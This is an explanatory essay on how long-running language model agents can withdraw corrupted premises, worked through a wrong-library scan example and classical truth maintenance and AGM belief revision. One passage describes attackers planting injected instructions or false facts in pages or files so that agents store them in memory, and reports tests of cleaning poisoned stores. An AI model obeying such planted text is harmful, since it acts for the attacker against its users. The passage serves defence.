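# Retracting corrupted premises in long-context language model agents

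## What it takes to withdraw a corrupted premise

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, calling tools such as a web search or a security scanner and reading what they return. Along the way it relies on many statements that it has not checked. Each of these is a premise, whether it came from a user, a tool, a document or the agent itself, and whatever the agent works out from its premises is a derived conclusion. Some premises turn out to be corrupted because somebody made a mistake, the facts changed, or an attacker planted the text. By then the agent may have done much work that depends on them. Withdrawing a corrupted premise means ceasing to rely on it and on every conclusion that has no other support. Philosophers and computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models existed. It is awkward for agents because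 their premises and conclusions sit together in one long run of text.

### How an agent's history builds up

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, builds its prompts. The surrounding software sends the model a prompt. If the model outputs a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the user writes again, the software sends the whole conversation along with the new message. The new prompt always begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the server can reuse earlier computation. To preserve this reuse, Codex avoids editing earlier messages. If the user changes the working directory midway, the software appends a message with the new directory and leaves the old message unchanged.

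A model's context window is the text it can read at once when it produces its next output. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's Claude documentation, compares it to working memory and gives its size as up to a million tokens (word fragments) for current models such as Claude Fable 5.2. The window holds instructions, user messages, tool results and the model's own replies. On recent Claude models, it also holds by default the "thinking blocks" from earlier turns, which contain the model's reasoning before it answered.

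Long jobs overflow even a large context window, and the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the history with something shorter. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Google's Gemini CLI prompts the model for a structured snapshot of the conversation, while Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. In the newer version that Bolin describes, Codex's compacted history includes an encrypted item that the user's software cannot read. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a lighter measure, in which the server replaces the oldest tool results with placeholders once the history passes a set length.

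Agents also keep a memory store, which holds records outside the context window that they can load into it later. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the store is a directory of files where the model writes notes as it works. It reads them back as tool results at the start of the next session. Other systems extract facts and summaries from each conversation and show the model old entries while it writes new ones. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes this as "memories are written from memories". In one of the paper's runs, a model wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns of conversation.

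The model's weights don't change during the task, so what the agent knows about its task at turn 40 is what it can reread. Provenance is a record of where a statement came from and what it was derived from. A conversation log labels each message with who produced it (user, tool or model), but ordinarily doesn't record which earlier messages it was derived from.

### A scan of the wrong library

Suppose a company asks an agent to prepare a new release of an online service that depends on an outside software library. At turn 4 a scanning tool reports that the library passed its security scan. At turn 6 the agent reads the library's release page. The scan report and the release page both show recent updates, so the agent could conclude from either one that the library is actively maintained. At turn 9 it combines the scan result with company policy and concludes that the service may use the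 library. At turn 12, because the tests also pass, it concludes that the service can ship on Friday, and at turn 20 it emails customers that date. At turn 40 the user writes that the scan was of a different library.

| Turn | Item in the history | What it rests on | Right response after turn 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The library passed its security scan | The scanning tool's report | Stop relying on it |
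| 6 | The release page shows recent updates | The page | Keep |
| After 6 | The library is actively maintained | The scan report or the release page; either is enough | Keep, on the release page alone |
| 9 | The service may use the library | The scan result and company policy | Withdraw |
| 12 | The service can ship on Friday | The turn 9 conclusion and the passing tests | Withdraw |
| 20 | An email gives customers the Friday date | The turn 12 conclusion | Send a correction |

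The user's message is a retraction notice, which tells the agent to stop using an earlier premise. It doesn't mention the policy decision or the plan to ship on Friday, so the agent has to infer that it must withdraw both. The test results are still valid, but they can't clear the library because the policy requires a scan. The conclusion about maintenance still holds because it has alternative support in the release page. Withdrawing it too would be over-withdrawal. The opposite failure, under-withdrawal, would mean shipping on Friday with an unscanned library.

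The agent should also not conclude that the library is unsafe. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) explains why formally. Let E₀ be the initial evidence, R the items withdrawn from it, E₁ = E₀ \ R the evidence that remains, and Cl(E) everything that follows from a body of evidence E. A conclusion stays justified only if it belongs to Cl(E₁). Withdrawing a statement Q removes Q from the evidence without adding not-Q. Once the scan report is withdrawn, neither "the library is safe" nor "the library is unsafe" follows, so the obvious next step is to scan the right library. If it passes, the agent can restore the conclusions of turns 9 and 12, now supported by the new scan.

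The user's correction at turn 40 is what philosophers call an undercutting defeater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits John Pollock with distinguishing this from a rebutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. For example, if an object looks red and we then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, its look is no longer good evidence of its colour, though it may still be red. A second scan that found a vulnerability would be a rebutting defeater.

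The same distinction applies to the email. The agent no longer has grounds for promising Friday, but it also has no grounds for announcing a delay, since a clean scan might arrive on Thursday. An accurate correction would tell customers that the date is unconfirmed. The agent has to send one because the email has already reached people, and changing the agent's own records won't recall it.

### Noticing, locating, withdrawing

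The agent in the example has to do three things, and it can fail at each separately. First, it has to notice that something is wrong. The user's message makes this easy; without it, the agent would have had to spot the mismatch itself, perhaps from a package name in the report's header. Second, it has to locate the fault by connecting "the scan" in turn 40 with one report thirty-six turns earlier, and not with the test run or a scan of some other component. Third, it has to withdraw the consequences of that fault.

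Evaluations often combine noticing a fault, changing the plan and recovering into a single score for whether the agent finished its task. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, made tools fail on purpose and recorded each of these steps separately, using reasoning and ordinary versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek (R1 and V3) and Qwen3. The reasoning versions noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer of the faults but changed their plan 10.4 points more often, and they recovered no better or worse. A score for recovery alone would have hidden both differences. The models are older and the faults had just occurred, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current agent would handle a mistake from thirty-six turns back. They do show that agents that notice more faults do not necessarily change their plans more often.

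### Honest error, outdated fact, planted text

The scan of the wrong library is an honest error. According to *Tools Fail* (2024), a tool's output is accurate only if the inputs are correct, the context is correct and sufficient, and the tool works. Here the scanner worked, but its input was wrong. Malformed input usually triggers an error message, but a well-formed request for the wrong thing runs without one, and its result spreads into later steps.

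A premise can also go out of date. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, describe a simulated case very close to the library example. An assistant verifies a library. The library passes because a model it uses passes, and the model passes because its signing key is valid. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions in passing that the key has been revoked. Six sessions after that, the user asks the assistant to publish the library. The assistant, running on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna with a plain memory of facts, found the old passing verdict and published without a check. Every record had been true when the assistant wrote it. Wang and colleagues propose presenting such a verdict to the agent as unsettled, never as false, because losing its justification does not disprove it.

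Finally, an attacker may plant the premise in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a file. The planted text can be an injected instruction, written so that the agent will treat it as an order, or a plausible false fact. Once the agent copies either into its memory store, it can keep influencing later sessions. *memorywire* (2026) reports tests of seven procedures for cleaning a poisoned store. Deleting entries from untrusted sources, which relies on knowing where each entry came from, worked best. Detectors that examined only content did little better than doing nothing, because the planted facts looked ordinary. In the hardest case, a directive was inside an otherwise true memory from a trusted source, and no automatic procedure could remove it without also destroying the true part.

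In the library example, the agent must withdraw turns 9 and 12 whatever the source of the corruption, but the source affects what else is in doubt. If the corruption was an honest mix-up, the scanner's other reports are probably sound. If the scan was of the right library and a vulnerability came to light at turn 30, the turn 9 conclusion was correct when the agent reached it, and the agent only has to stop using it now. If an attacker forged the scan report, they may also control the release page, in which case the conclusion about maintenance loses its alternative support too.

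### Why deleting one line is not enough

Deleting the scan report from turn 4 is not enough to withdraw the premise. By turn 40, the history also contains the sentence that the service may use the library, the plan to ship on Friday and the text of the email. A compaction summary may have reduced all this to "library cleared, release Friday", and a note in the memory store may repeat it to the next session. Each restatement now serves as a premise even without the report. Deleting the report also removes the one item that could have shown the mistake, since it named the library that the tool had actually scanned. Routine clearing of old tool results can have the same effect unintentionally.

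The clearest measurements come from privacy research on making agents forget secrets. Ameur and colleagues use the example of a user who tells an assistant a new door code. The assistant records the code in a daily summary and as a separate fact, and a week later it copies the code from the summary into a profile entry. Deleting the user's message leaves the code in all three. When the researchers made only the original messages unreadable, an attacker with access to the storage could still recover 67 of 71 secrets from memories that Qwen2.5-7B had written.

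*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had seen a secret and then lost the source record with matched agents that had never seen it. One direct question recovered the secret from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in about two thirds of cases, compared with none in the control group. The summaries in that test were verbatim copies, so the result is better evidence of how the leak works than of how often it would happen in practice. A second experiment, more relevant to corrupted premises, stored only the parts of the secret in separate records, along with a rule for joining them, so a search for the original wording would have found nothing to delete. The Qwen, Mistral and Phi-3 models still rebuilt the secret in 62 to 99% of cases.

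Saleh and colleagues reduced recovery of the deleted information to zero by using complete provenance to remove or rebuild every summary that drew on the deleted record. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) reports that, in the summaries, deleting only the raw record was statistically indistinguishable from doing nothing. Rewriting the summary from cleaned input, dropping it, or replacing it with a redaction marker all removed the residue. These repairs depend on knowing which summaries to change, and the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that lossy summarising destroys the links needed to find them.

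The premise can also persist in the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* instructs developers who remove injected text from a history to also remove every later thinking block, and notes that Claude then works without that reasoning. In the example, this would remove any reasoning about the tests and the release page along with the reasoning about the scan.

In privacy research, though, a secret has to become unreadable wherever it went, so it is reasonable to destroy everything it might have influenced. A corrupted premise can stay readable as long as nothing relies on it, and sound conclusions that happened to draw on it should survive. Erasing everything derived from the scan report would remove the conclusion about maintenance, which the agent has good reason to keep.

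### What to give up, and how

Two classical accounts address what a reasoner should give up. Truth maintenance, which dates from computer science in the 1970s, stores the reasons for each belief and withdraws any belief that has lost its reasons. The AGM postulates, named after the logicians Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, govern, among other things, the removal of a specified sentence from a set of beliefs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* calls contraction. Their guiding idea is to give up no more than necessary.

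There are three practical views on how an agent should withdraw a corrupted premise. The first is that the model should read the retraction notice and reconsider its own conclusions, as in the experiments of Park and colleagues. The second is that outside software should keep dependency records, which are stored links from each conclusion to its premises, and follow them forward from the withdrawn premise to find the cascade, the full set of conclusions that may have to be withdrawn. The third is that the agent should discard the history rather than repair it, for instance by rollback, which restores the agent to a state saved before turn 4 and continues from there.

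## Truth maintenance: withdraw whatever has lost its reasons

The basic rule of truth maintenance is that a reasoner should hold a belief only while some recorded reason supports it. The AGM postulates instead prioritize losing as little as possible. Almeida and Casals (2026) note in *From Doyle to AGM* that an AGM belief set does not mark which beliefs the reasoner derived from others.

Jon Doyle described the best-known early system in his 1978 master's thesis at MIT and in the 1979 paper *A Truth Maintenance System*. In *Truth Maintenance*, McAllester (1990) judged that Doyle's lasting contribution was the general idea of a separate module for maintaining beliefs, more than any particular mechanism. The name "truth maintenance" is misleading because the module checks whether beliefs have reasons and cannot check whether they are true. Doyle (1983) called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive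 name.

### Nodes and justifications

Doyle's design has two parts, a reasoner and a maintenance system. The reasoner, which would be the language model in the library example, has the subject knowledge and draws the inferences. It passes a record of each inference to the maintenance system, which works out what the reasoner may currently believe. The two parts handle the same statement differently, as de Kleer (1986) explains in *An Assumption-based TMS*. The reasoner can apply a general rule about scanned libraries to a particular one, while the maintenance system treats each statement as an indivisible symbol and computes only which symbols follow from which.

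Every statement has a node, which is labeled IN if the reasoner currently believes the statement and OUT if it does not. A statement and its negation have separate nodes and can both be OUT, so OUT does not mean false.

A justification records one inference. It consists of an IN-list and an OUT-list, and it is valid when every node on the IN-list is IN and every node on the OUT-list is OUT. A node needs only one valid justification to be IN. If both lists are empty, the justification is always valid, which suits something the reasoner accepts outright. The OUT-list allows default beliefs, which the reasoner holds unless something on the list becomes IN. An undercutting defeater, such as the user's message at turn 40, naturally belongs on this list.

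The library example then looks like this:

| Node | Justification | Before turn 40 | After turn 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, Page, Policy, Tests, Email: what the agent has read or done | Both lists empty | IN | IN |
| Mix-up: the scan covered a different library | None until the user's message | OUT | IN |
| Scan: the report describes this library | Report is IN, Mix-up is OUT | IN | OUT |
| Maintained: the library is actively maintained | Scan is IN; or, separately, Page is IN | IN | IN |
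| Approved: the service may use the library | Scan and Policy are IN | IN | OUT |
| Friday: the service can ship on Friday | Approved and Tests are IN | IN | OUT |
| Correction: customers need a correction | Email is IN, Friday is OUT | OUT | IN |

Report stays IN because the tool did return a passing report. At turn 40, the inference from that report to this library fails. Email also stays IN, and because Friday is on Correction's OUT-list, losing Friday becomes a reason to write to the customers again.

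### The relabelling procedure

In outline, Doyle's procedure runs as follows.

1. The reasoner adds or removes a justification. If the node's label stays the same and its current support is intact, the procedure stops.
2. Otherwise the system collects every node whose present label depends on the changed node, every node that depends on those, and so on. An IN node may have several valid justifications, but the system has picked one as its current support, and only that one counts here.
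3. The system erases the labels of all the nodes it has collected.
4. It examines the erased nodes using only the labels that remain. If a node has a justification that is valid on those labels, the node becomes IN and that justification becomes its current support. If all of its justifications already fail, it becomes OUT. Each new label may settle others, so the system repeats this step until nothing changes.
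5. Any nodes still without a label depend on each other in a circle. If the circle runs through IN-lists alone, all of them become OUT.
6. The system checks whether any node that the reasoner has marked as a contradiction is now IN, and reports the changed labels to the reasoner.

At turn 40, the user's message gives Mix-up a justification, so Mix-up changes from OUT to IN. The system then finds the nodes affected by this change. Scan is affected because its support required Mix-up to be OUT. Approved depends on Scan, and so does Maintained, assuming that the scan was its current support. Friday depends on Approved, and Correction depends on Friday. The system erases the labels of these five nodes and leaves the other nodes alone.

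Scan becomes OUT because its only justification now fails. Approved then becomes OUT because it needs Scan, and Friday becomes OUT because it needs Approved. Maintained loses its first justification, but its second needs only Page, whose label the system never erased. Maintained becomes IN again, now supported by the release page. Correction becomes IN because the email exists and Friday is OUT. These results match the responses the example required, and the system computes them without any information about libraries or scans.

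The system keeps the justifications after the labels change. If a scan of the right library passes at turn 45, the reasoner gives Approved a new justification from that scan and the policy. Friday then returns to IN through the justification recorded at turn 12, and the reasoner doesn't have to repeat the inference. De Kleer calls restoring earlier conclusions this way "unouting" and points out that the reasoner may have skipped some inferences while Approved was OUT. The system cannot restore conclusions that the reasoner never reached, so the reasoner must either rerun its rules, at the risk of repeating work, or accept that some consequences will be missing.

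### When two claims support each other

Suppose that after turn 9 the agent saves the summary "library cleared for use" to its memory store and cites its own conclusion as the source. At turn 25 it checks again whether the service may use the library, finds the summary, and records it as another reason for approval. Approved now has two justifications, one from Scan and Policy and one from Summary, while Summary's only justification is Approved.

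This does no harm while Scan is IN. Once Scan is OUT, two labellings satisfy every justification. Approved and Summary can both be OUT, or they can both be IN, each justified by the other. A check that only tested whether each node still had a believed reason would accept the second labelling, and the agent would go on treating the library as approved.

Doyle's system excludes circular support by requiring support to be well-founded. This means the IN nodes can be ordered so that the current support of each uses only earlier nodes, apart from any that it requires to be OUT. Before turn 40, one such order is Report, Scan, Policy, Approved, Summary. Without Scan, Approved would have to come after Summary and Summary after Approved, so neither can stay IN. Step 3 enforces this by erasing both labels before examining either node, so that neither can be used to support the other. De Kleer compares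 removing a justification to garbage collection in the programming language Lisp, which frees the memory of objects that a program can no longer reach, even if those objects still point to each other.

All the information about the library in both claims came from the scan. The summary is a copy of the conclusion, so the agent learned nothing new by finding it at turn 25. If a security officer had independently confirmed the summary in writing, Summary would have a justification from outside the circle, and Approved could properly rest on it.

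Circles that pass through OUT-lists are harder to handle. If two nodes each require the other to be OUT, the system has to choose which one is IN. A node that requires itself to be OUT has no stable label. De Kleer notes that detecting such loops takes a lot of computation, and that some nodes may switch between IN and OUT many times before the system settles.

### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

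The user's message named the faulty premise, but often the reasoner finds only that its beliefs conflict. Suppose the user has written nothing, and at turn 30 the agent reads a security advisory that lists a flaw in the library version it has installed. According to the scanner's manual, the scanner detects every flaw on that list, yet the report showed none. Three beliefs conflict: that the report describes this library (Scan), that the advisory applies to the installed version (Advisory), and that the scanner detects every listed flaw (Coverage). The reasoner marks a node as a contradiction and records these three beliefs as its justification.

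The remedy is dependency-directed backtracking, which comes from Stallman and Sussman's *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis*. In Doyle's version, an assumption is a node whose current support has a nonempty OUT-list, so the reasoner believes it by default. Suppose all three beliefs are assumptions, with Advisory holding unless the versions differ and Coverage holding unless the scanner's database was old. The system traces the current supports back from the contradiction to these assumptions. It records the set {Scan, Advisory, Coverage} as a "nogood", a combination that cannot hold together, so that the reasoner can avoid it in future. Then it picks one member as the culprit and justifies a node on the culprit's OUT-list, using the remaining assumptions and the culprit's IN-list.

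If Scan is the culprit, Mix-up receives a justification from Report, Advisory and Coverage. The reasoning is that the advisory applies and the scanner would have caught the flaw, so the report must have been about something else. Mix-up becomes IN, and the relabelling proceeds as it did at turn 40.

The same construction works equally well for the other two beliefs. If the system picks Advisory as the culprit, it concludes that the advisory concerns another version, so Approved and Friday stay IN and the service ships. If it picks Coverage, it concludes that the scanner's database was out of date. Approved again stays IN, because the example's policy requires only a passing scan. The choice of culprit therefore determines whether customers receive a flawed service on Friday, but the recorded dependencies show only that at least one of the three beliefs is wrong. To choose well, the reasoner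 needs other information, such as how often the scanner's database is out of date.

The method does narrow the search. The older technique, chronological backtracking, undoes the most recent decision first, whether or not it caused the problem. De Kleer illustrates the waste with a puzzle that has three two-way choices, x, y and z, each of which feeds a slow calculation. The results for x and y must differ, and so must the results for y and z. Trying every combination takes 24 slow calculations, and chronological backtracking takes 14. When x and y clash, for example, chronological backtracking tries another value of z, which cannot help. Dependency records would avoid eight of the 14, leaving one calculation for each value of each variable. The library agent's latest decision before turn 30 was to email customers the Friday date, and undoing it would not resolve the conflict between the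 report and the advisory.

### Labels made of assumptions

De Kleer objected that Doyle's system holds only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. Once it has rejected the scan, it cannot easily work out what would follow if the advisory were wrong instead. De Kleer's assumption-based system therefore replaces each node's IN or OUT label with a list of the combinations of assumptions that would be enough to derive the node.

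An assumption here is a decision to take something for granted. An environment is a set of assumptions, and a node *n* holds in an environment *E* if *n* follows from *E* together with the recorded justifications. The label of *n* is a set of environments with four properties:

- It is consistent: no environment in it contains a nogood.
- It is sound: *n* really does follow from each environment in it.
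- It is complete: every consistent environment from which *n* follows contains at least one environment in the label.
- It is minimal: no environment in the label contains another.

To find out whether *n* holds in a consistent environment *E*, the system only has to check whether some environment in *n*'s label is a subset of *E*.

The system builds labels from the bottom up. For each justification of a node, it takes one environment from each antecedent's label and forms their union, repeating this for every combination. It pools the results from all the node's justifications, then deletes any environment that contains a nogood or a smaller environment. If the node's label has changed, the system updates the nodes that depend on it.

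For the library, let *s* be the assumption that the scan report describes this library, *r* that the release page is accurate, *p* that the policy is current and *t* that the test results are sound. Maintained follows from the scan report alone or the release page alone, so its label is {*s*}, {*r*}. Approved needs both the scan and the policy, so its label is {*s*, *p*}. Friday also needs the tests, so its label is {*s*, *p*, *t*}. Suppose the agent also concludes that other teams should adopt the library, because it is both maintained and approved. Combining those two labels gives {*s*} ∪ {*s*, *p*} = {*s*, *p*} and {*r*} ∪ {*s*, *p*} = {*r*, *s*, *p*}. Labels must be minimal, so the system drops the second set, which contains the first. The conclusion needs the scan report even if the release page is accurate.

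| Conclusion | Label | Holds in {*r*, *p*, *t*}? | Label after declaring {*s*} a nogood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintained | {*s*}, {*r*} | Yes | {*r*} |
| Approved | {*s*, *p*} | No | Empty |
| Friday | {*s*, *p*, *t*} | No | Empty |
| Other teams should adopt it | {*s*, *p*} | No | Empty |

The table shows two ways to remove the scan. The agent can work in the environment {*r*, *p*, *t*}, which leaves out *s*. No label changes, and if the user later admits to having misread the report, the agent puts *s* back. Or the reasoner can declare {*s*} a nogood, and the system then deletes every environment that contains *s*. De Kleer recommends contradicting an assumption like this as the only reasonable way to retract a justification, but it is hard to reverse, because deleting a nogood can force the system to restore other nogoods that it had made redundant, and potentially to revise every label.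 Working without *s* also fits a retraction notice better, since declaring {*s*} a nogood treats the premise as false.

Circular support needs no special treatment. When {*s*, *p*} propagates from Approved to Summary and back, Approved's label does not change because it already contains that set. If each node's only justification were the other node, both labels would be empty.

The gain is larger when nobody knows which assumption is wrong. If *a* and *c* are the assumptions behind Advisory and Coverage, the conflict makes {*s*, *a*, *c*} a nogood. The system can keep *s* with *a*, *s* with *c*, and *a* with *c* as separate possibilities, each combined with *r*, *p* and *t*, without deciding which assumption to reject. Maintained holds in all three possibilities, so the agent can go on relying on it while it investigates. Approved and Friday fail in the third, which shows the agent that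 the release depends on the result.

### What the labels cost

Doyle's system recomputes labels when a premise fails. In the example, it had to erase and recompute five. De Kleer's system computes the labels in advance and then uses a subset test to answer each question. This is worthwhile if the reasoner often switches between sets of assumptions and the labels stay short.

Labels in an assumption-based system can become very long. Suppose a release depends on ten checks, and either of two independent sources is enough for each check. A Doyle-style system stores 21 justifications, two for each check and one for the release. In an assumption-based system, the release's label must list every way of picking one source per check, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 environments, none of which contains another. With twenty checks, the justifications rise to 41 and the environments to more than a million. The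 alternative support that protects sound conclusions from over-withdrawal also makes the labels grow exponentially.

De Kleer knew that *n* assumptions allow 2ⁿ environments, but held that the system was practical even with a thousand assumptions, because it would be hard to construct a problem that forced it to consider every environment. McAllester was less optimistic, writing that even simple if-then rules without cycles can easily make a single query take exponential time and space. A system that tracks one set of premises at a time needs at most linear time and space for the same query, at least when it has no OUT-lists. Provan (1988) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems* that computing labels takes time exponential in the number of assumptions for almost all Boolean expressions. The ten-check example is not contrived, so it supports the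 more pessimistic view.

Finding even one explanation in terms of a given set of assumptions is NP-hard, according to *Abductive and Default Reasoning*, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Later designs avoided some of the growth in labels. DeCoste and Collins (1991) presented *CATMS*, a variant that prevents label explosions while keeping most of the speed at query time. *Focusing ATMS Problem-Solving* uses a cost function to guide the search, and the space it explores grows only polynomially with the number of assumptions, even where full labels would grow exponentially.

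Doyle's method is the better fit for an agent that has received a clear retraction notice. The agent has one history and one premise to remove, so it has little use for the consequences of every other combination of premises. De Kleer makes much the same distinction, describing conventional systems as suited to finding one solution and the assumption-based system as suited to finding all of them. The labels are worth maintaining when several premises are in doubt and the agent wants to know which conclusions hold in every case.

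### What the reasoner has to supply

Both systems rely on the reasoner to divide its beliefs into discrete statements and recognise when two of them are the same. De Kleer calls it crucial that equivalent statements share a node, and leaves the matching to the reasoner. An agent might write "the service may use the library" at turn 9, "library cleared" in a summary and "dependency approved" in a release checklist. If these become three nodes with no justifications linking them, withdrawing the first leaves the other two IN.

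The reasoner also has to record how its sources support each conclusion. A list that gives the scan report and the release page as sources for Maintained does not show whether the conclusion needs both or just one. A system that always assumes both are needed withdraws Maintained wrongly, while one that always assumes either is enough keeps Approved based on the policy alone. Early truth maintenance systems received each justification from a program that had just applied an explicit rule, so the record matched the inference. A language model, however, may consult a document without using it, or use one that it doesn't cite. *MemShift* (2026) concludes that what a model read or cited when it wrote a memory is not a sound record of what the memory depends on. Agent memories built on the classical idea, such as *PACMI* (2026) and the one proposed by Wang and colleagues, have to get these dependencies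 from a language model.

It is also unclear how well truth maintenance scales. Almeida and Casals report that most early systems ran on toy examples, partly because the computers of the time were limited. The few exceptions include the diagnostic program GDE, which used de Kleer's system.

Finally, someone has to establish that a premise has failed. A user can do this directly, as at turn 40. A contradiction can narrow the search to a short list of suspect premises, but only if the reasoner notices and reports it. In the original example there was no advisory, and a passing report about the wrong library conflicted with nothing else in the history, so every label would have stayed IN, with well-founded support, until the user wrote.

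## The AGM postulates: give up no more than necessary

While truth maintenance starts from recorded reasons, the AGM theory starts from the beliefs themselves and sets conditions that any rational change to them must meet, whatever mechanism carries it out. Before they worked together, Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson had studied changes in legal codes, and Peter Gärdenfors had studied conditional sentences. In *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985), they proved that the operations satisfying a short list of postulates are exactly those produced by an explicit recipe for removing a belief.

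### Belief sets and three operations

The theory represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set K, which contains every sentence that follows from it. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is the set of logical consequences of A. K is infinite, so no real agent could write it down. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore interpreted it as what the agent is committed to believing, which is more than the agent actually has in mind.

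For any sentence *x*, the theory defines three operations:

- Expansion, K + *x*, adds *x* and removes nothing, so K + *x* = Cn(K ∪ {*x*}).
- Contraction, K ÷ *x*, removes *x* and adds nothing.
- Revision, K \* *x*, adds *x* and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

The retraction notice at turn 40 calls for contraction, while a second scan that found a vulnerability would call for revision.

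Only expansion has a single natural definition. If an agent believes two unrelated sentences and must stop believing their conjunction, it can drop either one, and there is no logical reason to prefer either. The postulates therefore constrain contraction and revision without determining a unique result.

### The postulates

These are the postulates for contraction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them. The first six are basic, and the last two are supplementary.

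| Contraction | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ *x* = Cn(K ÷ *x*) | The result is a belief set |
| Success | If *x* is not a logical truth, *x* ∉ K ÷ *x* | The agent stops believing *x* |
| Inclusion | K ÷ *x* ⊆ K | The agent gains no beliefs |
| Vacuity | If *x* ∉ K, then K ÷ *x* = K | Removing an absent belief changes nothing |
| Extensionality | If *x* and *y* are logically equivalent, K ÷ *x* = K ÷ *y* | Wording makes no difference |
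| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ *x*) + *x* | Putting *x* back restores every original belief |
| Conjunctive overlap | (K ÷ *x*) ∩ (K ÷ *y*) ⊆ K ÷ (*x* ∧ *y*) | A belief that survives the removal of *x* and the removal of *y* survives the removal of "*x* and *y*" |
| Conjunctive inclusion | If *x* ∉ K ÷ (*x* ∧ *y*), then K ÷ (*x* ∧ *y*) ⊆ K ÷ *x* | If removing "*x* and *y*" costs the agent *x*, it also costs everything that removing *x* would |

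Revision has a matching list:

| Revision | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K \* *x* = Cn(K \* *x*) | The result is a belief set |
| Success | *x* ∈ K \* *x* | The agent believes the new information |
| Inclusion | K \* *x* ⊆ K + *x* | The agent gains only what follows from K and *x* |
| Vacuity | If ¬*x* ∉ K, then K \* *x* = K + *x* | Without a conflict, the agent loses nothing |
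| Consistency | K \* *x* is consistent if *x* is | The agent resolves any conflict |
| Extensionality | If *x* and *y* are logically equivalent, K \* *x* = K \* *y* | Wording makes no difference |
| Superexpansion | K \* (*x* ∧ *y*) ⊆ (K \* *x*) + *y* | Learning "*x* and *y*" yields nothing beyond learning *x* and then adding *y* |
| Subexpansion | If ¬*y* ∉ K \* *x*, then (K \* *x*) + *y* ⊆ K \* (*x* ∧ *y*) | If *y* fits the beliefs held after learning *x*, it yields nothing less either |

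Two identities connect revision and contraction. The Levi identity, K \* *x* = (K ÷ ¬*x*) + *x*, defines revision in terms of contraction. The agent stops believing not-*x*, then adds *x*. The Harper identity, K ÷ *x* = (K \* ¬*x*) ∩ K, defines contraction in terms of revision. To stop believing *x*, the agent works out what it would believe if *x* were false and keeps only the present beliefs that would survive. This is the result a retraction notice should produce, because the agent stops believing *x* without coming to believe that *x* is false, since not-*x* was never in K.

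The AGM postulates assume that the facts stay the same while the agent learns about them. If an agent knows that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both, and hears that it is the book, it can conclude that there is no magazine. If it hears instead that somebody has since put a book there, it cannot rule out the magazine. Logicians call this second kind of belief change updating. Attaching times to sentences is one way to handle both kinds. "The library had no known flaw at turn 4" can stay in the belief set after a flaw comes to light at turn 30, although the agent can no longer use it to justify a release.

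### Removing the scan result

Let *s* be the belief that this library passed its security scan and *f* the belief that the service can ship on Friday. Suppose the agent has beliefs about nothing else, so K = Cn({*s*, *f*}). Because the agent believes both *s* and *f*, K contains both "if *s* then *f*" and "if *f* then *s*". Nothing in K marks *f* as a conclusion drawn from *s*. An agent that had confirmed the Friday date without relying on the scan would have the same belief set.

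To contract K by *s*, Alchourrón and colleagues look for the largest subsets of K that do not imply *s*, which they call remainders. This example has two remainders: Cn({*f*}), which keeps the Friday date, and Cn({*s* ↔ *f*}), which keeps the claim that the service can ship on Friday if and only if the library passed. No remainder can keep both, because together they imply *s*. A selection function then picks the best remainder or remainders, and K ÷ *s* is what the selected remainders have in common.

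| Selected remainders | K ÷ *s* | Does the agent still believe in Friday? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one with the date | Cn({*f*}) | Yes |
| Only the one with the link | Cn({*s* ↔ *f*}) | No |
| Both | Cn({*s* → *f*}) | No |

Each of these results is compatible with all eight contraction postulates, so an agent that learns it scanned the wrong library and still plans to ship on Friday violates none of them.

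Gärdenfors proposed supplying the missing information with an order of epistemic entrenchment, in which *x* < *y* means the agent would give up *x* more readily than *y*. The order is transitive. A sentence is never more entrenched than its consequences, and a conjunction is as entrenched as its less entrenched conjunct. Sentences outside the belief set rank lowest, and only logical truths rank highest. When *x* is not a logical truth, a belief *y* survives the removal of *x* if and only if *x* < (*x* ∨ *y*).

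Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, retells Gärdenfors's illustration of this rule, about a man who may or may not wear his hat only because it is raining. The library works the same way. Since *s* is equivalent to the conjunction of "*s* or *f*" and "*s* or not *f*", the rule reduces to comparing those two sentences. The first amounts to "the service can ship on Friday even if the library did not pass", and the second to "the service can ship on Friday only if the library passed". The agent keeps the Friday date only if the first is more entrenched. The same test applies to its other conclusions:

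| Conclusion | Which is more entrenched? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The library is actively maintained | "Even if it did not pass", because of the release page | Keep |
| The service may use the library | "Only if it passed", which is the company's policy | Withdraw |
| The service can ship on Friday | "Only if it passed", because the release needs approval | Withdraw |

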